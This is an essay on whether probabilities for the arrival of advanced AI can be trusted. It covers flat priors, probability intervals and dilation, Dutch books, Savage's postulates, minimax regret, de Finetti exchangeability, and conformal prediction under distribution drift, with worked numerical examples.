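If we split probability evenly among the possibilities, the chance that advanced AI will arrive before 2040 depends on how we list them, even when our information about AI stays the same. If the list is "before 2040" and "not before 2040", the chance is 50%. If the list is the rest of the 2020s, each decade from the 2030s to the 2090s, and "2100 or later, or never", two of the nine possibilities fall before 2040, so the chance is 22%. If the list is each year from 2027 to 2039 and "later or never", thirteen of the fourteen possibilities fall before 2040, so the chance is 93%.

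Using a continuous scale doesn't remove the difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes an argument by the philosopher Jake Chandler that spreading belief evenly over a quantity spreads it unevenly over the quantity's inverse, even when both describe the same thing. Climate scientists face this problem because they can describe ice in a cloud by how long it stays there or by how fast it falls. Suppose someone is sure that the remaining work on advanced AI will take between 5 and 50 years at a steady pace. If they spread belief evenly over the number of years, the chance of finishing within 10 years is 5/45, or 11%. If they spread it evenly over the pace, which runs from 2% to 20% of the work per year, the chance is 56%, because finishing within 10 years requires a pace of at least 10%.

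An even split works for a coin because we know from physics and long series of tosses that the coin is nearly symmetrical. When we give two fighters even odds only because we know nothing that favors either one, we still don't know whether they are evenly matched.

A flat prior, which treats every value of an unknown quantity as equally likely, can also lead to surprisingly confident conclusions. In *Holes in Bayesian statistics*, Gelman and Yao (2020) consider an experiment whose estimate of a treatment's effect is just one standard error above zero, which researchers would normally call weak evidence. With a flat prior, the probability that the treatment helps is 84%, which means betting on it at odds of about 5 to 1. Gelman and Yao warn that regularly offering such bets could consistently lose money, because experimenters often study effects no larger than their standard errors. With a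 bell-curve prior centred on zero with a spread of one standard error, the probability falls to 76%, or odds of about 3 to 1. Models of AI's arrival also need priors, and a flat prior isn't neutral there either.

### Probability intervals

If an even split is arbitrary, a natural alternative is to give a range. Someone might give the fair coin exactly 50% and the fight a range of 20% to 80%. We can think of the range as a committee whose members each have precise credences that fit the evidence. When new information arrives, every member updates by Bayes' rule, and the new range runs from the lowest resulting credence to the highest.

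A range can express a distinction that many people make in practice. In a problem from Daniel Ellsberg (1961), an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice implies that red is more likely than blue, and the second implies the opposite, so no assignment of exact probabilities fits both. Resilience doesn't explain these choices, because the bet is on one draw, with no later evidence to respond to. With a range, red has a probability of exactly 1/3 and blue has anything from 0 to 2/3, and these people prefer to bet where they know the odds.

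The main drawback of ranges is dilation, in which the range for an event widens whichever piece of information arrives (Seidenfeld and Wasserman, 1993, *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities*). In Gelman's example, the chance of heads goes from exactly 1/2 before the witness speaks to a range of 0 to 1 afterwards, whether the witness says the results matched or differed. The philosopher Roger White used a similar example to argue that this is irrational, because if you know you will end up with a range of 0 to 1 whatever you hear, you should have that range already.

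This is less strange when we look at individual committee members. A member who gives the boxer a 90% chance will give heads 90% on hearing "matched" and 10% on hearing "differed", and these average to 50%. A member who gives the boxer 10% will do the reverse. Each member is coherent, and the range looks the same after either report only because it doesn't record which member holds which view. Wheeler (2021), in *Moving Beyond Sets of Probabilities*, traces dilation to people assuming independence without justification. Hearing that the results matched is irrelevant to whether the coin landed heads only if the boxer's chance is exactly 1/2, and nobody knows whether it is.

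Choosing narrower ranges wouldn't always prevent dilation. In *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) note that anyone who accepts that fair coins exist and wants to rule out dilation must give up nontrivial ranges. Gong and Meng think dilation is a useful warning that the modeller doesn't know how the new information relates to the question, and that collecting more data of the same kind won't fix this.

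The second problem seems more serious for a subject like AI. Someone who starts with a range from 0% to 100% can never narrow it by updating each committee member in the ordinary way. Suppose a piece of evidence is nine times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false. A member at 50% moves to 90%, but one at 1% moves only to 8%, and there are always members closer to zero who barely move, so the range stays the same. A range of 10% to 90% would become 50% to 99%. So a person who wants to learn has to exclude the extremes at the outset, and then justify 10% and 90% instead of 50%.

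Dempster's rule can escape from total ignorance, as it did with the boxer, but it can also lead to a certain loss, which is worse. Gong and Meng show this with three prisoners, A, B and C. One of them, chosen at random, will be paroled, and the other two will be executed. A asks the guard to name one of the other two who will be executed. Dempster's rule raises A's chance of parole from 1/3 to 1/2 whichever name the guard gives. Before asking, A should therefore be happy to sell for 34 cents a ticket that pays a dollar if A lives. After the answer, A should be happy to buy it back for 49 cents, and so loses 15 cents for certain. Whichever name the guard gives, the rule in effect assumes that he would always give that name when free to choose, which can't be true of both names. Updating each committee member separately gives A a range from 0 to 1/2, which is wider than the original 1/3 but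 doesn't lead to a guaranteed loss.

Wheeler replies that these contradictions are no reason to reject intervals in general. Modern interval theories start by ruling out sure losses. This excludes Dempster's rule except in harmless cases, and leaves dilation as the only remaining anomaly of those Gong and Meng describe. Even a wide range can be enough for a clear decision. For example, A should swap fates with C if possible, because C's chance is between 1/2 and 1. When ranges overlap more, people need a further rule for choosing, and Wheeler concedes that no single rule is clearly best.

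### Outcomes nobody has listed

Whether we state a probability as a single number or an interval, we need a list of possible outcomes. The philosopher Adam Elga imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How likely is the next object to be toothpaste? We can't list what else might be in the bag, whereas we know that an urn holds marbles of certain colours.

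Understanding Uncertainty's *Uncertainty in Science* gives a more ordinary example of how a model can leave things out. If one egg in 1,000 has a double yolk and eggs are independent, two eggs from the same box will both have double yolks one time in a million. But double yolks are much more common in some flocks, so one in 1,000 may be wrong for this box. Eggs in a box also tend to come from the same flock, so finding one double yolk makes another more likely. A statistician can correct the model for both problems, but not for surprises that nobody has thought of.

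The statistician Spiegelhalter (2020) makes a similar distinction. Uncertainty about events, a model's parameters and the choice of model can, at least potentially, be quantified. Other uncertainty lies outside the model and comes from possibilities nobody has considered, major scientific errors nobody has recognised, and ambiguities in the question.

Advanced AI could develop in a way that nobody foresaw and that fits neither "before 2040" nor "not before 2040" clearly, even though those two answers seem to cover every case. A forecaster can set aside, say, 10% for "something nobody has thought of". But to update that 10% on new evidence, they would need to know how likely the evidence would be if the unknown possibility were true, and they can't work that out for a possibility they can't describe. They would have the same problem if they used a range of 5% to 20% instead.

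## If a decision must be made anyway, is an untested probability better than none?

Governments have to decide how to prepare for advanced AI before anyone can list everything it might do. Many Bayesians think the need to decide is a reason to use probabilities. They argue that anyone who decides under uncertainty relies on beliefs about what is likely, and that the rules of probability apply to beliefs on any subject, so nobody has to validate those rules again for AI.

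### Bets that lose for certain

In the 1920s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti independently proposed measuring a credence by the price at which a person would bet. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, compare the method to sharing a cake by letting one child cut and the other choose. John names a price for a ticket that pays $100 if an event happens, and Patrick then decides who buys and who sells. If John thinks the event has a 25% chance but names $10, he risks having to sell for $10 a ticket he thinks is worth $25. If he names $40, he risks having to pay $40 for it. He avoids both risks only by naming $25, so his price reveals his credence. This assumes that John has an exact price in mind, doesn't care whether he buys or sells, and is betting sums small enough for every dollar to matter equally to him.

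Ramsey and de Finetti showed that if someone's betting prices break the rules of probability, a bookmaker can combine bets so that the person loses money whatever happens. Philosophers call this a Dutch book. Suppose Ana gives advanced AI a 30% chance of first arriving before 2035, a 20% chance from 2035 to 2039, and a 40% chance before 2040. Each number looks reasonable by itself, but the first two add up to 50%, not 40%. A bookmaker offers tickets that pay $1 if AI first arrives in the stated period. He sells Ana "before 2035" for 30 cents and "2035 to 2039" for 20 cents, and buys "before 2040" from her for 40 cents.

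| Advanced AI arrives | Ana's ticket prices, net | Ana collects | Ana pays out | Ana's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2035 | −10¢ | $1 | $1 | −10¢ |
| 2035 to 2039 | −10¢ | $1 | $1 | −10¢ |
| 2040 or later, or never | −10¢ | 0 | 0 | −10¢ |

Ana thought all of these prices were fair. If she changes 40% to 50%, she no longer faces a certain loss. In 1955, Kemeny and Lehman independently proved that if a person's prices obey the rules, no finite set of bets at those prices can guarantee a loss.

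Ana could also refuse to bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* discusses this objection and several others. If a bookmaker took the opposite side of each bet, Ana would be certain to gain 10 cents, so it isn't obvious why only the possible loss should count against her. Some sensible credences also lead to certain losses. Someone who can't compute a distant digit of pi might reasonably give a 10% chance that it is a 7. But mathematics fixes the digit, so any credence other than 0% or 100% allows a bet that is bound to lose.

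The argument is more convincing if we treat the loss as a symptom of inconsistency. Ana values the same thing at 50 cents under one description and 40 cents under another, which is a mistake even if she never meets a bookmaker. Ramsey and de Finetti both saw incoherence as a kind of inconsistency.

### Savage and small worlds

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), the statistician Leonard Savage reached a similar conclusion from people's preferences, without requiring anyone to bet. In his example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, check it in a saucer first, or throw it away. The consequence of each act depends on whether the egg is rotten. If it is, breaking it into the bowl ruins the other five, while using the saucer leaves a five-egg omelet and a saucer to wash.

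Savage set out seven postulates for preferences among such acts. One requires that a person can compare any two acts and that the preferences don't go round in a circle. Under another, the sure-thing principle, a state of the world in which two acts have the same consequence should not affect the choice between them. Pawitan and Lee illustrate it with a race between horses A, B and C. If you prefer a bet that pays $100 when A wins to one that pays $100 when B wins, you should keep that preference when both bets also pay $100 if C wins. People who prefer known odds in Ellsberg's urn problem break this principle, because they reverse their preference between red and blue when both bets also pay out on yellow.

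Savage proved that anyone who satisfies all seven postulates chooses as if they had given every event a probability and every consequence a numerical value, or utility, and then picked the act with the highest average utility. The probabilities are derived from preferences the person already has, so the proof doesn't establish which preferences to start with. Savage wrote that he would mainly use the postulates "to police my own decisions for consistency".

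Not everyone accepts the postulates as a standard of rationality. People often violate them, and Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, argued that defenders can't dismiss this as human error. Shafer preferred to see an expected-utility calculation as an analogy between the decision at hand and a gambler's choice in a game of chance. The analogy may be convincing in one case and not in another, so anyone who uses it has to argue for it each time.

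Savage limited his theory to "small worlds", problems that people have deliberately narrowed until they can look ahead properly. He explained this limit by contrasting two proverbs, "Look before you leap" and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". Taken to its extreme, the first would mean choosing a single plan for the rest of your life now, after considering every possible state of the world. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" and thought people couldn't even plan a picnic or play chess that way. He had no general rule for choosing a small world and suspected that choosing one took judgment and experience.

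*The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), an essay by Savage's son, describes a small world as one in which you could list every situation you might face and the chance of facing it. The essay responds to *Radical Uncertainty*, a book by the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, who complain that many economists have applied the theory well beyond such cases.

The value of preparing for advanced AI depends on much more than when it arrives, including who builds it, how well they control it and how quickly other people copy it. The two states "advanced AI before 2040" and "no advanced AI before 2040" look like a small world only because they leave those things out. Savage's remedy for such gaps was to divide the states further. If the cook doesn't know whether one rotten egg spoils an omelet, the two states of the egg become four. With ten yes-or-no unknowns about AI, the two states would become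 2,048, and the list would still leave out anything that nobody had thought of.

The Violet Hour's blog essay *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset* applies a similar worry to everyday decisions. A poker player who knows the game benefits from estimating the chance that an opponent holds a certain hand. Someone who doesn't know the rules, or even what a deck of cards contains, would do better to ask how the game works than to estimate probabilities. The essay quotes a defender of explicit numbers who argues that people must set priorities anyway and already do so by roughly weighing likelihoods and stakes, so stating the probabilities should improve their reasoning. The Violet Hour replies that this is true only for people who already have a good enough picture of the possibilities. Other people can't fix the problem by imitating an ideal Bayesian, who would have a complete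 list of possibilities and unlimited time to think. They have neither, so they may do worse by copying the calculations.

### Coherent at 1% and at 99%

Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance that advanced AI will arrive before 2040 and a 99% chance that it won't, and another gives 99% and 1%. Both are coherent, so no bookmaker can construct a certain loss for either of them, and each could satisfy all of Savage's postulates. They would bet against each other at even odds, and if the bet could be settled, one of them would lose. The rules of probability don't help to predict which one, because that depends on what happens with AI.

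So the Bayesian reply justifies the rules, which the critics had mostly not disputed, but it doesn't show that any particular number, or any method of producing numbers, deserves trust. Someone could pick 1% or 99% at random and then make all their other credences consistent with it.

The statistician Lucien Le Cam explained the gap with an analogy that Stark quotes at length. A shopkeeper has to weigh everything in the shop by lifting items and comparing them by hand. If the comparisons are consistent enough, they determine a weight for every item, up to the choice of unit, just as consistent preferences determine probabilities. But ten thousand peas that feel identical in pairs could easily differ noticeably when divided into two piles of 5,000. A customer would want to know whether a stated weight came from the shopkeeper's hand or from a scale, which could show that the shopkeeper was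 wrong. Le Cam complained that the Bayesian theory of his day didn't even claim to make statements that an impartial observer could check.

Le Cam also objected that the theory treats every kind of uncertainty alike and gives people no way to communicate the reasons for their opinions. He concluded that it was "wonderfully attractive but grossly oversimplified" and that people should use it with the same care as the physics of a perfect gas.

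### Alexander's defence of one-off probabilities

Scott Alexander accepts that a probability doesn't show how much evidence is behind it, but he doesn't see this as a fault. His 2024 Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* points out that ordinary words have the same limitation. He would say no if asked whether vaccines cause autism, because of dozens of excellent studies, and he would also say no if asked whether drinking monkey blood does, because nobody has ever suggested it and it would be strange if it were true. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence he has can ask him.

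That is a fair answer to Le Cam's complaint about communication, as long as people do ask. But readers of a government report often can't question the person who produced a probability in it.

Alexander's main argument is that good forecasters' probabilities help people make better decisions. His example is Samotsvety, a team of highly successful forecasters. Suppose they give a 17% chance that the US president will be impeached. Their forecasts are well calibrated, and they revise the number sensibly as news comes in. An oil company that based its decisions on their numbers would do better in the long run than one that used random numbers. If a critic insists that 17% isn't really a probability because the event can happen only once, Alexander offers to call it a "shmrobability" and keep using it in the same way.

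This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that probabilities for single events are meaningless. But the oil company's benefit depends on Samotsvety's record of answering many similar questions well, which is a form of validation. The forecasters have no such record on the arrival of advanced AI.

Alexander agrees that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about impeachment, tomorrow's rain or a coin, which is close to the ordering that Narayanan and Kapoor use. He still thinks a number is the best way to express a lightly held opinion. He argues that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%, and that people find this absurd only because they do know things, such as that most technologies haven't destroyed the world. The 50% is doubtful, since the probability from an even split changes with how someone lists the possibilities,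 but his case for using numbers doesn't depend on it. A person who has weighed the evidence and thinks an outcome fairly unlikely loses nothing by saying "about 20%", as long as listeners don't mistake the number for a measurement.

Some years earlier, Alexander had argued that people can't avoid such judgments. He imagined a president who learns that a flying saucer will land within a day. No model covers this, yet the president would probably put the military on alert, but not banana plantations. Alexander inferred that the president must judge the aliens more likely to attack than to ask for bananas.

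Vaden Masrani, who works on Bayesian methods in machine learning, replied to the saucer argument in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, a 2020 public letter. He thinks the president would come up with possible actions, look for objections to each and choose the one that best withstood them, without assigning any probabilities. This process can also produce options that weren't on the original list. When a friend was wondering whether to quit a job, Masrani asked whether the friend could go part-time or take a leave of absence, rather than comparing the expected value of quitting and staying.

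Masrani also objects to using bare numbers as arguments. The philosopher Toby Ord had started from the view, which he attributed to experts, that AI has roughly a one in two chance of outperforming people at almost every task within a century. Masrani imagines a rival expert who puts the chance at 0.00001%, and a third who says it is a thousand times greater than one half. The third number breaks the rules of probability, because no chance can exceed 100%. Those rules give no reason to prefer Ord's number to the rival's, so Ord and the rival would have to discuss evidence about AI.

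Masrani argues that calibration measures the forecaster, not the future. Of Alexander's 37 predictions for 2019 made with 80% confidence, 31 came true. Masrani says a few hundred pub quiz questions could have taught us the same thing about Alexander's confidence. This comparison goes too far, because an oil trader has good reason to prefer a forecaster with a record on political questions to one with a record on quizzes.

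### What a refusal implies

A simple example shows that both sides are partly right about choices. Suppose a disaster would cause a loss of 100, and a precaution that costs 1 would cut the loss to 50. If *p* is the probability of the disaster, the precaution saves 50 × *p* on average, which is more than it costs if *p* is above 2%.

A government that declines the precaution acts as if the probability were below 2%, even if its officials refuse to name a number. In that sense Alexander is right that a decision implies a judgment. But declining implies only an upper limit, since the officials might believe the probability is 1% or one in a billion. If they buy the precaution, they act as if the probability were above 2%, which could mean 3% or 99%.

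Even the 2% limit holds only if they accept the example's other assumptions. They may doubt that the precaution would halve the loss. If it would save only 10, the disaster would have to be more than 10% likely to justify it. They may have a better use for the money, or expect a cheaper precaution next year. They may also have followed a neighbouring country without thinking about likelihoods, as Masrani's account allows. Then "below 2%" describes their choice without describing any belief they held. In each case, they learn nothing about the disaster's probability by declining the precaution.

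Working out the implied limits can expose inconsistent decisions. Suppose one department declines the precaution because it thinks the disaster is too unlikely, while another spends 1 on a different measure that would reduce the same loss by only 20. The second measure is worth buying only if the probability is above 5%. The government is acting as if the probability were both below 2% and above 5%, and it could get more protection for the same money by buying the first measure instead.

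The break-even point also shows how accurate a probability needs to be. If reasonable estimates of the disaster range from 5% to 60%, the precaution is worth buying at every estimate in that range, and officials don't need to settle which one is right. If the precaution cost 10, the break-even point would be 20%, which falls within the range, and the choice would depend on which untested estimate officials used. An untested probability is therefore most useful when it could be badly wrong without changing the decision.

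### Choosing without a probability

Researchers at RAND, including Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, developed a method called robust decision making for problems of deep uncertainty, such as long-term water and climate policy. Analysts start with a proposed plan and use computer models to test it in many possible futures. They look for common features among the futures where it fails, change the plan to deal with them, and test it again. They want a plan that does reasonably well across many futures, even if another plan would do better in the one that seems most likely. Toward the end, they may return to the break-even question and ask how likely the remaining bad futures would have to be for a different plan to be better.

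Analysts often compare plans by their regret, the difference between how a plan turns out and how the best available plan would have turned out in the same future. The minimax regret rule is to choose the plan whose largest possible regret is smallest. Savage proposed it in 1951 while reworking the ideas of the statistician Abraham Wald, whose work is also the starting point of Giocoli's history, *From Wald to Savage*. Applied to the precaution, it works like this:

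| | Total cost if no disaster | Total cost if disaster | Regret if no disaster | Regret if disaster | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't act | 0 | 100 | 0 | 49 | 49 |
| Act | 1 | 51 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the disaster happens, a government that didn't act loses 100 when it could have lost 51, so its regret is 49. If the disaster doesn't happen, a government that acted has wasted 1. Since 1 is less than 49, the government should act, and it doesn't need to estimate a probability to decide this.

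But when there are two options and two outcomes, someone who uses minimax regret to avoid stating a probability still acts as if they had said 50%. If a precaution costs *c* and would save *s* in a disaster, the regret is *c* for acting needlessly and *s* − *c* for failing to act before a disaster. The rule favours acting when *c* is less than *s* − *c*, which means when *c* is less than half of *s*. Someone who gave the disaster a 50% chance and compared average costs would make the same choice.

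The list of futures matters for the same reason. If an alien landing would also cause a loss of 100, and a defence costing 1 would halve it, an analyst using minimax regret would buy the defence, however unlikely a landing is. Analysts avoid this result by leaving alien landings off the list, which means they have already judged landings too unlikely to consider.

Without an explicit probability, the answer depends on the assumed losses. If the loss from the disaster is 1,000 instead of 100, and the precaution still halves it, the regret for not acting rises from 49 to 499, and the rule would lead to acting even if the precaution cost 200. If the loss stays at 100 but the precaution costs 30, the regret is 20 for not acting and 30 for acting, so the rule leads to doing nothing. Estimates of the losses from advanced AI, and of the cost of reducing them, can be as untested as the probability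 of its arrival.

Sarma and colleagues describe this problem on both sides of the debate about preparing for AGI. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are unprepared, the harm could be severe and easy to see. If it arrives in 2050, early preparation may seem to have done little harm. But badly designed rules can protect large companies from competitors and discourage useful research, and nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. An analyst who leaves out these harms can justify almost any amount of precaution by pointing to a possible catastrophe.

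Sarma and colleagues recommend starting with measures that would be useful whether AGI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a different technology. These include hiring technical experts, learning to evaluate AI systems and setting up forums for international coordination. Other policies depend more heavily on a forecast, such as strict safety requirements that make sense only if AGI is near, or a decision to wait before helping workers adjust. For these, they suggest agreeing in advance on signs that would prompt a review, such as AI systems automating more than half of AI research. Officials who disagree about the date could still agree on the signs, though if AGI arrives within a few years, the signs may appear too late for a new policy to take effect.

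## Have statisticians shown when a model can be carried into a new setting?

Officials could rely more on a probability for the arrival of advanced AI if someone had shown that methods tested on other subjects also work there. Statisticians have proved several theorems about when a model will work in a new setting, but each assumes something about how the new cases relate to the old ones. An insurer moving into a new city can often defend such an assumption and check it later. For the arrival of advanced AI, some of the assumptions can't be checked in advance, and others are hard even to state.

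### When past cases inform the next one

The basic result is a theorem by Bruno de Finetti, who proved it in 1931 for events with two outcomes and in 1937 for quantities of any size, according to *Computable de Finetti measures* (2009). It applies to cases that a person judges exchangeable, meaning they consider "heads, heads, tails" exactly as probable as "tails, heads, heads" or any other reordering.

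If a person judges an endless series of flips exchangeable, their probability for any particular sequence of *n* flips with *h* heads must have the form

P(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = ∫₀¹ *p*ʰ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʰ d*μ*(*p*).

The expression *p*ʰ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʰ is the probability of that sequence when the flips are independent and each has the same chance *p* of landing heads. Here *μ* is the person's prior over the possible values of *p*, and the integral averages the expression over that prior. So the person must reason as if someone had picked a coin with an unknown bias and then kept flipping it. With a flat prior, for example, "heads, heads, tails" has a probability of 1/12, and so do the other two orders.

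The theorem explains why past frequencies are a guide to the next case. As the flips accumulate, the person's credence in heads on the next one moves toward the share of heads so far, unless their prior ruled out values near that share. Updating a beta prior, with its imaginary successes and failures, is a special case. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, point out that a person who treated the flips as fully independent would learn nothing from them about later flips. Under exchangeability, each flip carries information about the others, although no flip physically affects another.

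In his early work, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap thought that reason required anyone with no evidence about the order of outcomes to judge them exchangeable. *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic* (Huttegger, 2016) explains that de Finetti instead saw exchangeability as a personal judgment that already presupposes some knowledge of the situation. Someone who makes this judgment must learn from frequencies to be consistent, but consistency doesn't require anyone to make it in the first place.

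De Finetti also studied cases that are similar but not interchangeable, such as flips of two different coins, or medical trials with men and women. The tossed and spun penny is another such case. A person can treat tosses as exchangeable with one another, and spins likewise, without treating a toss as equivalent to a spin. The formula then contains two unknown chances, *p* for tosses and *q* for spins, and a joint prior that links them. If the prior makes *p* and *q* equal, 10,000 tosses with about half heads will convince the person that a spin is also close to 50–50. If the prior treats *p* and *q* as unrelated, the same tosses leave their opinion about spins unchanged. The person has to choose the link, and if they choose badly, a few dozen spins would reveal the mistake but no number of tosses would.

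A forecaster could treat AI milestones and the arrival of advanced AI as two related kinds of case, and write down a prior that links success in predicting one to success in predicting the other. The forecaster couldn't yet test that link, because advanced AI hasn't arrived. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) presents exchangeability as a compelling reason to use Bayesian methods, and it is one for a long series of similar observations. But the arrival of advanced AI is a single event, with no order to rearrange, so the forecaster must first decide which series it belongs to, which is the reference class problem again.

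### Two curves that fit the same data

Many forecasts extend a trend instead of counting past cases. Suppose some measure of AI ability starts at 1 and doubles every year, reaching 2ᵗ after *t* years. A logistic curve, which rises steeply and then levels off, can look almost the same at first. The one below, 1000/(1 + 999 × 2⁻ᵗ), has a ceiling of 1,000.

| Year | Doubling | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
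| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

The curves differ by 3% at year 5, which a small measurement error would hide, but by a factor of 34 at year 15.

Three more years of data would reveal a ceiling of 1,000, but not a much higher one. A logistic curve with a ceiling of one million reaches about 31,700 at year 15, again only 3% below steady doubling. In general, a logistic curve falls 3% below steady doubling only when it reaches about a thirtieth of its ceiling. An analyst who can measure to within 3% therefore can't rule out any ceiling more than about 30 times the latest value. To judge whether growth will continue, they need other evidence, such as a known physical limit or the cost of further growth.

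A good fit can mislead people with simpler data too. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, fitted straight lines to two simulated data sets, one generated from a straight line and the other from a curve. The lines fitted almost equally well, with typical errors of 0.31 for the first data set and 0.30 for the second. Beyond the range of the data, the line gave good predictions for the first data set but very poor ones for the second.

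Phosphorus feeds algae in lakes, and a straight line describes the relationship reasonably well (on a logarithmic scale) when phosphorus levels are moderate, but fails when they are very low or very high. Bartley, Hanks and colleagues (2019) use this example in *Identifying and characterizing extrapolation in multivariate response data* to motivate methods for detecting extrapolation, which they tried on more than 7,000 American lakes. An older method they build on calculates how unusual a new case is compared with the cases used to fit the model, and flags it if it is more unusual than any of them. This also catches new combinations. A deep lake surrounded by farmland might be flagged even if the data include many deep lakes and many farmland lakes, because few or none are both.

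A flag means the prediction may be unreliable, but it doesn't measure the error. For a model of a trend over time, the flag is also not very informative, since every future date lies outside the dates in the data.

### When only the mix of cases changes

A model is easiest to carry into a new setting when that setting contains the same kinds of case in different proportions. Suppose half the drivers in an insurer's home city are young. Each year, 10% of young drivers and 4% of older drivers make a claim, so the overall rate is 7%. In a new city only 20% of drivers are young, so the insurer should expect a rate of 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 4% = 5.2%. In effect, the insurer counts each young driver in the old records as 0.4 of a driver and each older driver as 1.6.

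Statisticians call this situation covariate shift. The reweighting works if drivers of the same age file claims at the same rate in both cities and the insurer knows the new city's age mix. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2019 proof by Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues that similar weights can preserve the guaranteed accuracy of prediction intervals under these conditions. Other researchers have handled the reverse case, in which the mix of outcomes changes, as when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same.

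A year of claims from the new city would show whether the insurer's assumption was right. But if the new city has many motorcyclists and the old one had none, the insurer's data include no motorcyclists to count more heavily. Pfister and Bühlmann warn that outside the observed range, predictions under covariate shift can be "arbitrarily wrong" unless the analyst adds further assumptions.

Reweighting could help us judge forecasts of AI milestones. If a forecaster's record consists mostly of questions about test scores, and next year's questions are mostly about economic effects, we could estimate next year's accuracy by giving more weight to the economic questions in the record, provided the forecaster stays equally good at each type. As with the motorcyclists, reweighting can't help with the arrival of advanced AI, because the records contain no earlier arrivals to give extra weight to.

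### Prediction intervals when conditions drift

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered in the early 2000s, can put an interval around the output of any prediction model. Suppose a model predicts daily electricity demand, and we have its errors for 99 days that played no part in building it. If the 90th smallest error is 40 megawatts, our interval for the next day is the model's prediction plus or minus 40 megawatts. If all 100 days are exchangeable, the next day's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking by size, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This works even if the model is poor, although the intervals will then be wide.

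Barber and colleagues worked out how much of this guarantee survives when the days are not exchangeable. They give each past case a weight *w*ᵢ between 0 and 1, usually higher for more recent cases. Coverage is the chance that the interval contains the true value, and they proved that

loss of coverage ≤ Σ *w*ᵢ d(*Z*, *Z*ⁱ) / (1 + Σ *w*ᵢ).

Here *Z* is the whole sequence of cases, including the new one, and *Z*ⁱ is the same sequence with the new case and past case *i* swapped. The distance d is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If the cases are exchangeable, swapping two of them does not change the distribution of the sequence, so every distance is 0 and the guarantee holds in full.

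If the cases are independent, conditions drift by at most *ε* per step, and each step into the past multiplies a case's weight by *ρ*, the bound on the loss of coverage is 2*ε*/(1 − *ρ*). With *ρ* = 0.99 and *ε* = 0.0001, a 90% interval still covers the truth at least 88% of the time. With *ε* = 0.01, the bound is 200 percentage points, so it guarantees nothing. If conditions instead changed abruptly *k* cases ago and have been stable since, the loss is at most *ρ*ᵏ. With *ρ* = 0.99, that gives no guarantee for the first case after the change, but limits the loss to 37 percentage points after 100 new cases and 5 points after 300.

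Barber and colleagues also tried the methods on records of electricity transfers between two Australian states from 1996 to 1999. Ordinary conformal intervals with a 90% target contained the true value 85.2% of the time, largely because transfers became harder to predict in the middle of the period. Weighted intervals contained it 89.0% of the time. When the team shuffled the records into random order, which makes them exchangeable, the ordinary intervals reached 89.9%.

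In a second test, using the 2020 US presidential election, the team fitted a model to 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone and predicted the change in the Democratic vote in 1,957 counties elsewhere. The ordinary 90% intervals contained the true change only 74.3% of the time, even though all the counties were voting in the same election.

Later work has improved the bounds. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) replaces total variation with a distance that is often much smaller, and gives an example in which only the new bound can guarantee 90% coverage. Analysts still need some limit on how different the new case is. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that total variation is impractical to estimate without knowing the distributions, so it instead uses unlabelled data (cases whose outcomes haven't been recorded yet) to help estimate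 the loss of coverage. An insurer can collect such data by listing its new customers, but AI forecasters have no comparable list of cases for the arrival of advanced AI.

Barber and colleagues write that no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions if the new case "bears no resemblance" to the old data. In their own method, giving every past case a weight of zero is always safe, but the interval then includes every possible value. For the arrival of advanced AI, it would include every date from tomorrow onward and the possibility that advanced AI never arrives.

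To get a narrower interval, a forecaster must assume that the approach to advanced AI will resemble the recent past. They may not need to know exactly how much the two differ, because Barber and colleagues think rough knowledge, such as knowing that conditions drift slowly, is often enough to choose good weights. But forecasters disagree about whether AI development will drift slowly or change abruptly.

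### Bounds outside the data

Pfister and Bühlmann contrast two attempts to go beyond the data. Researchers can use a laboratory measurement of gravity to calculate how much energy a rocket needs, because the laws of physics connect the two. But they can't safely assume that a drug tested on adults will affect infants the same way, because nobody fully understands the mechanism.

Their method is for people who have no such mechanism to rely on. In its simplest form, it assumes that outside the data a curve is never steeper than its steepest observed slope, *M*, and never shallower than its shallowest observed slope, *m*. If the last observation is at *x*₀, the value at a later point *x* must then satisfy

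*f*(*x*₀) + *m*(*x* − *x*₀) ≤ *f*(*x*) ≤ *f*(*x*₀) + *M*(*x* − *x*₀).

The bounds widen as *x* moves away from the data, so the analyst can see how much of the uncertainty comes from extrapolating. A more flexible version limits the curvature instead of the slope. Either way, the analyst assumes that "nothing unexpected happens" to the slope or curvature beyond the observed range.

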